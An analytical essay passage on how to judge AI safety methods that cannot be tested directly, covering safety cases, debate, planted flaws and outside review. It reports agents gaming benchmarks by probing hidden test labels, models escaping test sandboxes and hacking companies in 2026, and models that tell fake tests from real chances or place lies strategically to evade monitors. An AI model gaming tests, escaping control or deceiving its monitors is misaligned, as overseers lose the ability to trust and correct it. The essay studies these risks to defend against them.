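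*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes how Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should trust statistics over mechanisms. Holman replies that the case mainly shows the influence of the drug industry's financial interests. If he is right, people with nothing to gain might have judged the same mechanism more sceptically. Either way, we can't estimate how often mechanisms mislead from a case that became famous because it went wrong.

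That requires counting many drugs, including the successful ones. Some people are born with a gene variant that changes how a protein works. If they get a disease more or less often than others, this is evidence that a drug acting on the protein would affect the disease. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, checked how well such evidence predicts a drug's success. They took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database, including only pairs for which somebody had developed a drug since 2000. They compared these with 81,939 known links between a gene and a trait, and found genetic support for 2,166 of the pairs.

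Their measure is the relative success, which divides the success rate of supported pairs by that of unsupported ones:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{X_G / N_G}{X_{!G} / N_{!G}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs that entered a phase of development and $X$ is the number that succeeded, with genetic support ($G$) or without it ($!G$). The relative success from the first trials in people to approval was 2.6, or 3.7 when the support came from a catalogue of inherited diseases caused by single genes. Genetic evidence predicted success better when there was more confidence about which gene was responsible, but the size of the gene's effect made no significant difference. The advantage was generally greatest in the later trials, which test whether a drug works.

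About 10% of drug programmes that enter trials end in approval, and about 7% of the pairs that reached trials had genetic support. If supported programmes are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as unsupported ones, their success rates would be about 23% and 9%. A company that tested only supported mechanisms would need about 4.3 programmes per approved drug, almost the same as in the invented example. But it would find only about 16% of the successful drugs, while the screen in the example kept 80% of the working methods.

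Rejecting every drug whose mechanism lacks genetic support would therefore pay only if an approved drug were worth less than the cost of about 11 programmes. If it were worth less than the cost of 10, testing drugs at random wouldn't pay either. So it makes sense to test drugs with genetic support first, but not to drop the others just because they lack it. The same is probably true of many favourable signs in AI safety, such as a clean explanation of a method's mechanism.

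The 2.6 estimate warrants some caution. Researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* says of earlier studies of this kind that it remains unclear how much such evidence would help a company choosing in advance. But King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that support from inherited diseases predicted later successes. The 2.6 estimate is also hard to reproduce because it depends on proprietary data, according to *ct-validation*, which presents an open alternative.

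The figure also applies only to mechanisms that companies had already chosen to develop. Minikel and colleagues checked how often genetic links to type 2 diabetes had led to a drug at all. Of 19 genes that cause inherited forms of the disease, 4 were targets of approved drugs. The 862 genes that large population studies had linked to the disease included only 3 more such targets. So evidence that doubles or triples the chance of success among well-vetted candidates can still be a very weak reason to expect an arbitrary idea to succeed.

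The comparison with neural networks is loose, mainly because a genetic variant is a natural experiment in living people. Carriers have lived with the altered protein all their lives, and researchers can see what happened to their health. A new safety method usually has no such record. The nearest equivalent is a measurement on an earlier model, which may not hold for the next one, whereas human biology hardly changes between one drug and the next. Approval is also a clearer outcome than alignment, because researchers can count deaths in a trial but not the situations in which a model would have misbehaved. On the other hand, they can copy a network, change it and rerun it thousands of times, which makes many AI experiments far cheaper than drug trials.

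### When a test takes half an hour

In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, five agents ran roughly 150 half-hour trials, each on one processor, in up to 48 hours. That is at most 1.6 agent-hours per trial. At the April study's price of $22 per agent-hour, including computing, each trial would cost about $35. This figure is rough because the two studies used different hardware.

With the error rates of the worked example, a screen saves 0.65 tests per proposal, or about $23. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so a person would have to judge each proposal in about nine minutes to break even. A language model could screen proposals for much less, but it would still reject some working methods. Even a free screen saves money overall only if a working method is worth less than about $1,100, the price of 32.5 tests. Almost any working safety method should be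 worth more than that, so at these prices researchers should test every proposal.

This supports Anthropic's suggestion that many cheap experiments could make up for poor research taste. Anthropic adds that the bottleneck may then move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. The formula shows why, because a benchmark is also a test with errors. Suppose a benchmark passes every method that works and 5% of those that don't. If researchers test 100 ideas and 10 work, the benchmark passes 14.5 on average, and about 69% of those work. If they test 1,000 weaker ideas and again 10 work, it passes 59.5 on average, and only 17% of those work. Researchers then have to work out which of the passing methods work, which may require reasoning about their mechanisms.

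Agents that exploit a benchmark make this worse. In the April study, some agents learned hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others grouped pieces of code by which language model had written them, because some models' code was correct more often. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent such shortcuts, but none of them predicted these. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

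Broad testing also made good use of an idea that a strict theoretical screen would have rejected. One of the agents' methods scored 0.93, where 1 means the strong model did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. The method used CCS, which searches for truth by consistency. Farquhar and colleagues had shown that CCS by itself cannot tell truth from other features, but the agents' method also compared the CCS probe's answers with the weak teacher's labels and gave less weight to examples where they disagreed. The labels could therefore supply some of the information that consistency lacks.

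### From small models to a production model

The scores in the April study came from one pair of small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights, judging which of two chat answers people would prefer. To test whether the methods depended on that task, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and programming, allowing changes only to their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, and the programming score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse. It relied heavily on what the strong model could predict without training, and that model was much weaker at judging code.

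Accounts differ on how the method that brought no clear gain on the production model, Claude Sonnet 4, ranked among the agents' methods. Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and give it a score of 0.78, well below the top result of 0.97. The method estimates how reliable the teacher's label is for each example. Where the label looks unreliable, it relies more on the strong model's own preference between the two answers. It trains the strong model on the corrected labels, uses the trained model to correct them again, and repeats this once more.

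Wen and colleagues traced the disappointing result to Sonnet 4's own preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They had asked the model to choose A or B in a single token, and think letting it reason first might have worked better.

Measuring those preferences requires running the model but not training it. Anyone considering the method for another model can therefore start by checking the step most likely to fail, as Steinhardt's rule recommends. One failed transfer of one method is weak evidence of how often results from small models carry over, but it does show that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee that a method will work on larger ones.

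Experiments that are easy to run therefore shift the need for screening to a later stage. Agents can produce hundreds of candidates, but a developer can try only a few of them on a production model. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with failures that appear only when a model works on its own for days, because each test would require a long run. They suggest training models to forecast the results of such experiments, so researchers can run only the most promising ones.

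## Arguments for methods that cannot be tested directly

Some claims about safety methods have no acceptable direct test, however much time or money a developer has. For example, a method might be meant to make an AI system turn down a real chance to escape its developers' control. A direct test would have to give the system that chance, and if the method failed, the developers might not be able to try again. They therefore have to use reasoning about the mechanism to help decide whether to rely on the method, not just to choose the first experiment.

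### Generalising without room for mistakes

Developers can train and test an AI only on safe inputs, but they need it to behave well on dangerous inputs, where it has an option that could lead to catastrophe and they are relying on it to refuse. In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

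Carlsmith doesn't think the lack of a direct test alone makes the problem very hard. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. He also points out that the moon landing worked the first time. However, both examples draw on knowledge that AI developers lack. People have long experience of how friends behave, including friends who could have done harm. The moon landing's engineers could test their engines beforehand and rely on well-understood physics.

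He also lists several things that make the problem worse for AI. Developers may be unable to tell whether behaviour is good even on safe inputs, or they may see that it is bad but be unable to train it away, as with jailbreaks. The AI may be working against them, and they can't read its reasoning from the network. Some inputs would be safe but don't exist yet. For example, nobody can show a model a world in which someone really has factored RSA-2048, or observe how it would behave if it were much more intelligent. Fewer inputs are safe as models improve, because a system that is good enough at hacking may be dangerous to run behind most available computer security.

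An obvious way round this is to fake the dangerous opportunity. Suppose a model turns down all of $n$ fake opportunities. If the real ones were exactly like them, the developer could be 95% confident that the model accepts a share $p$ of them no larger than the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 tests, this is 3 in 10,000. A model with that failure rate would have a 26% chance of accepting at least one of 1,000 real opportunities. The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell fake opportunities from real ones. A training-gaming model that could would pass every test, so its 10,000 passes would be no evidence of how it would respond to a real opportunity.

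Carlsmith's outline has four steps. Developers get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure it isn't faking its good behaviour, make sure the good behaviour carries over to dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that rule out going rogue. If the AI isn't faking, developers can study comparable changes of situation on safe inputs and use the results to judge the move to dangerous inputs, which they can't test. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the instructions, but he thinks the other steps need significant scientific progress, and he hesitates even to call the outline a plan.

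He does expect a lot from plain behavioural research. Developers can test a model on a huge range of safe inputs after every change, and he finds it plausible that AIs will soon have gone through far more testing than people do before being trusted with anything important. That would be an advantage, but developers would still need an argument that the results on safe inputs carry over to dangerous ones.

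### Tests that caused harm

All of this assumes that developers know which inputs are safe, and in the summer of 2026 several of them were wrong about that. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their controlled test environments and sometimes hacked other organisations, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also cites the magazine's own report that Anthropic's Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies.

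The incidents slowed experiments, including safety experiments. On 7 August OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on its Astra model until that work met stricter security controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many Astra training runs and evaluations were still waiting for a more secure environment, with safety and alignment work first in the queue. The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

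In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). By November, OpenAI had concluded that the responsible course was to train frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having the company's strongest models try to break out of the closed system to check that it holds.

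A closed system makes tests safer but less like real use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and then restored limited access. It concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real ones, so developers should pair tests with limited, monitored deployment that they can roll back.

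This is sensible as long as developers can undo the failures. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities, argues that releasing systems and fixing problems as they emerge is no longer enough for increasingly powerful AI. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying that AI laboratories need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both positions can be right for different failures, but Carlsmith's problem concerns failures that nobody can undo.

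### What stands in for the missing test

Researchers use several substitutes, and each works only if some assumption holds.

Researchers can test such a method indirectly by fine-tuning a model to misbehave in a known way and checking whether the method detects or removes the misbehaviour. They know the right answer, which they wouldn't for a flaw that arose by itself. They assume that a natural flaw would look similar inside the network and respond to the method in the same way. There is some reason to doubt this, because Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code in two ways and the internal changes differed. A detector developed on one version might miss the flaw in the other. A failure is probably more informative than a success, because if a method can't find a crudely planted flaw, researchers have little reason to trust it with one that a capable model is trying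 to hide.

Weak-to-strong experiments use a weaker model in place of the human supervisor. Their results carry over only if the gap between the weak and strong models resembles the gap between people and an AI that surpasses them, which is doubtful for at least two reasons. First, human mistakes differ from a small model's, and might be easier for a very capable model to predict and copy. Second, the strong model in these experiments usually has the relevant ability already, which is why one of the agents in the April 2026 study could ignore the teacher and rely on the model's most common answer. Nobody knows whether the most common answer is right when the question is one that no person can answer.

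The third substitute is to test smaller models and extrapolate. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it ran smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence of alignment before starting the large run it had put on hold. Extrapolation assumes that nothing important changes between the sizes tested and the size that matters. Sometimes methods work at least as well as expected in larger models, as with data filtering and the automated methods that Chen and colleagues studied. But Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment from insecure code consistently only in very large open models, so a developer who extrapolated from smaller ones would probably have called the data harmless.

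Using all three is better than using one, because the assumptions behind one can fail while those behind the others hold. But none of them involves a model with both the ability and a reason to deceive its testers in earnest, so agreement between them is weak evidence about that case.

### How a safety case joins argument and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case starts with a main claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. It also has to explain why the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the main claim.

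For the revised monitor proposal, the overall claim might be that an agent will rarely cheat on programming tasks at a particular company. The smaller claims could be that training no longer rewarded cheating, that the monitor catches most of the cheating that remains, and that people respond to its alerts in time. Developers can collect evidence on each of these. But concluding from the first that the model has no learned motivation to cheat requires a claim about a learned mechanism, and that claim will usually rest on argument.

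Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, worked through a more ambitious example. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Developers train the agent through debate to make it honest, and continue the training during deployment. The case rests on four claims, whose support varies a great deal:

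| Claim | Main support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Experiment, since researchers can measure how well it plays | Whether it avoided some strategies during training, so that training never corrected them |
| Playing well implies being mostly honest | Theory, from the theorems on debate | Whether enough useful arguments are stable, and whether people judge the last step correctly |
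| The agent stays about as honest during deployment | Some of each, since training continues and researchers can keep scoring debates | Whether the agent could change faster than training corrects it |
| The setting tolerates some errors | Neither so far, because it depends on a judgement about the particular work | Whether the agent can choose which errors to make |

The first claim includes something that nobody can currently test, even though it looks the most testable. An agent that never tries a dishonest strategy in training never loses points for it, and could still use the strategy later. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a guarantee that the agent explores enough during training. Measuring the agent's win rate doesn't provide that guarantee, because the win rate covers only the strategies the agent used.

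The claim about tolerating errors matters because the theory guarantees only that the agent is *mostly* honest. Suppose 1% of its answers are false. If a single false answer could cause a disaster and errors are random, 100 answers have a 63% chance of including at least one. If a disaster requires ten particular answers to be false, random errors will practically never cause it. But an agent that wanted to cause a disaster wouldn't make its errors at random. Over 1,000 answers, it could tell ten lies where they would do the most damage and still have an error rate of 1%. So the case requires either a setting where even ten well-chosen lies do no serious harm, or a reason to think the agent isn't choosing where its errors occur.

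The argument works only if all four claims are true. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be $0.9^4$, or about 66%. The ten safety methods, by contrast, protect people as long as any one of them works. If a claim is false, the agent could still be safe, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so. Buhl and colleagues present their work as a sketch, and say it could become a compelling argument if researchers solved the open problems it identifies.

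### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

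Many of the guidelines address issues that have come up in experiments. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review training data so that it doesn't reward cheating, keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

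Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full version a good list, but doubts that doing everything on it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. That seems right, because OpenAI's guidelines describe much useful evidence and many precautions, but leave each developer to write most of the argument that these make the risk acceptable. The debate sketch, by comparison, has an argument but lacks much of the evidence for it.

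In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage of development to the next. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders then proposed common standards, under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed set levels of capability. For the lowest level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the standards.

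### Motivated reasoning and how to limit it

A developer who writes a safety case usually wants to go ahead with the run. If no experiment can contradict her argument, little stops her from believing what suits her, even if she is honest. The safety researchers who submitted ideas to Chen and colleagues were also confident, and only the experiments showed that many of the ideas failed. A developer whose argument can't be tested may never get such a correction.

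Review doesn't automatically solve this. Suppose an unsound safety case has a one-in-ten chance of convincing a careful reviewer, and the team may rewrite it after each rejection. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of seven versions would pass is

$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$$

Real rewrites aren't independent, because the team learns from each rejection what the reviewer objects to, and this could make them worse. The process is much like training a model against a monitor, where the objections disappear whether or not the problem has been fixed. A reviewer should therefore see the rejected versions and ask what has since changed in the system as well as in the text.

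One reply to the objection is to write down predictions before the results are in. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents wrote a paper before training each method, and the paper could not be changed afterwards. A separate monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the paper left out an important detail. Approval applied only to that exact code. The aim was to stop anyone from rationalising a finding afterwards. Chen and colleagues also did not use one kind of test, the audits by conversation, to select methods, so that nobody could choose a method because it happened to do well on them.

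The same practice of recording predictions in advance works for a safety case only where the case predicts something observable. A developer can't wait for a takeover attempt to check a prediction about it, but can predict how a planted flaw will respond to the method, or how much misbehaviour the next larger model will show, and publish the number before measuring it. A run of correct predictions about such intermediate steps gives some reason to trust the reasoning behind the step that can't be tested. OpenAI's guidelines include a related practice called pre-mortems, in which people record their dissent before a run starts.

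Another reply is to bring in reviewers who don't gain from a favourable verdict. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

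Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices, but points out that this falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Relations between insiders and outsiders are also strained. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they acted within the working norms of the time, and that safety work depends on close and trusting cooperation with outside experts. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company replies that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it didn't dismiss them for raising concerns. Whoever is right, outside review is limited by the information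 reviewers receive.

The remaining reply is to name in advance the observations that would refute the case. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. A single clear attempt would refute the second claim if it occurred in a test, or the third if it appeared in the company's records. To check the first, reviewers could look for training rewards that favoured hiding something from a monitor.

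The claim about detection has to be established first, because if monitors would miss most subversion, finding none in the records means very little, and two of the other claims lose most of their support. Reviewers can test detection only by having models attempt subversion on purpose, so this claim depends on the assumption that planted flaws resemble natural ones. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which is already some reason for concern.

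Mowshowitz would like OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model intends or tries to do something misaligned, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Otherwise, a developer could report no incidents when the sandbox had in fact blocked attempts to escape. Those attempts would be evidence that the sandbox works, but also that the model wants to get out.
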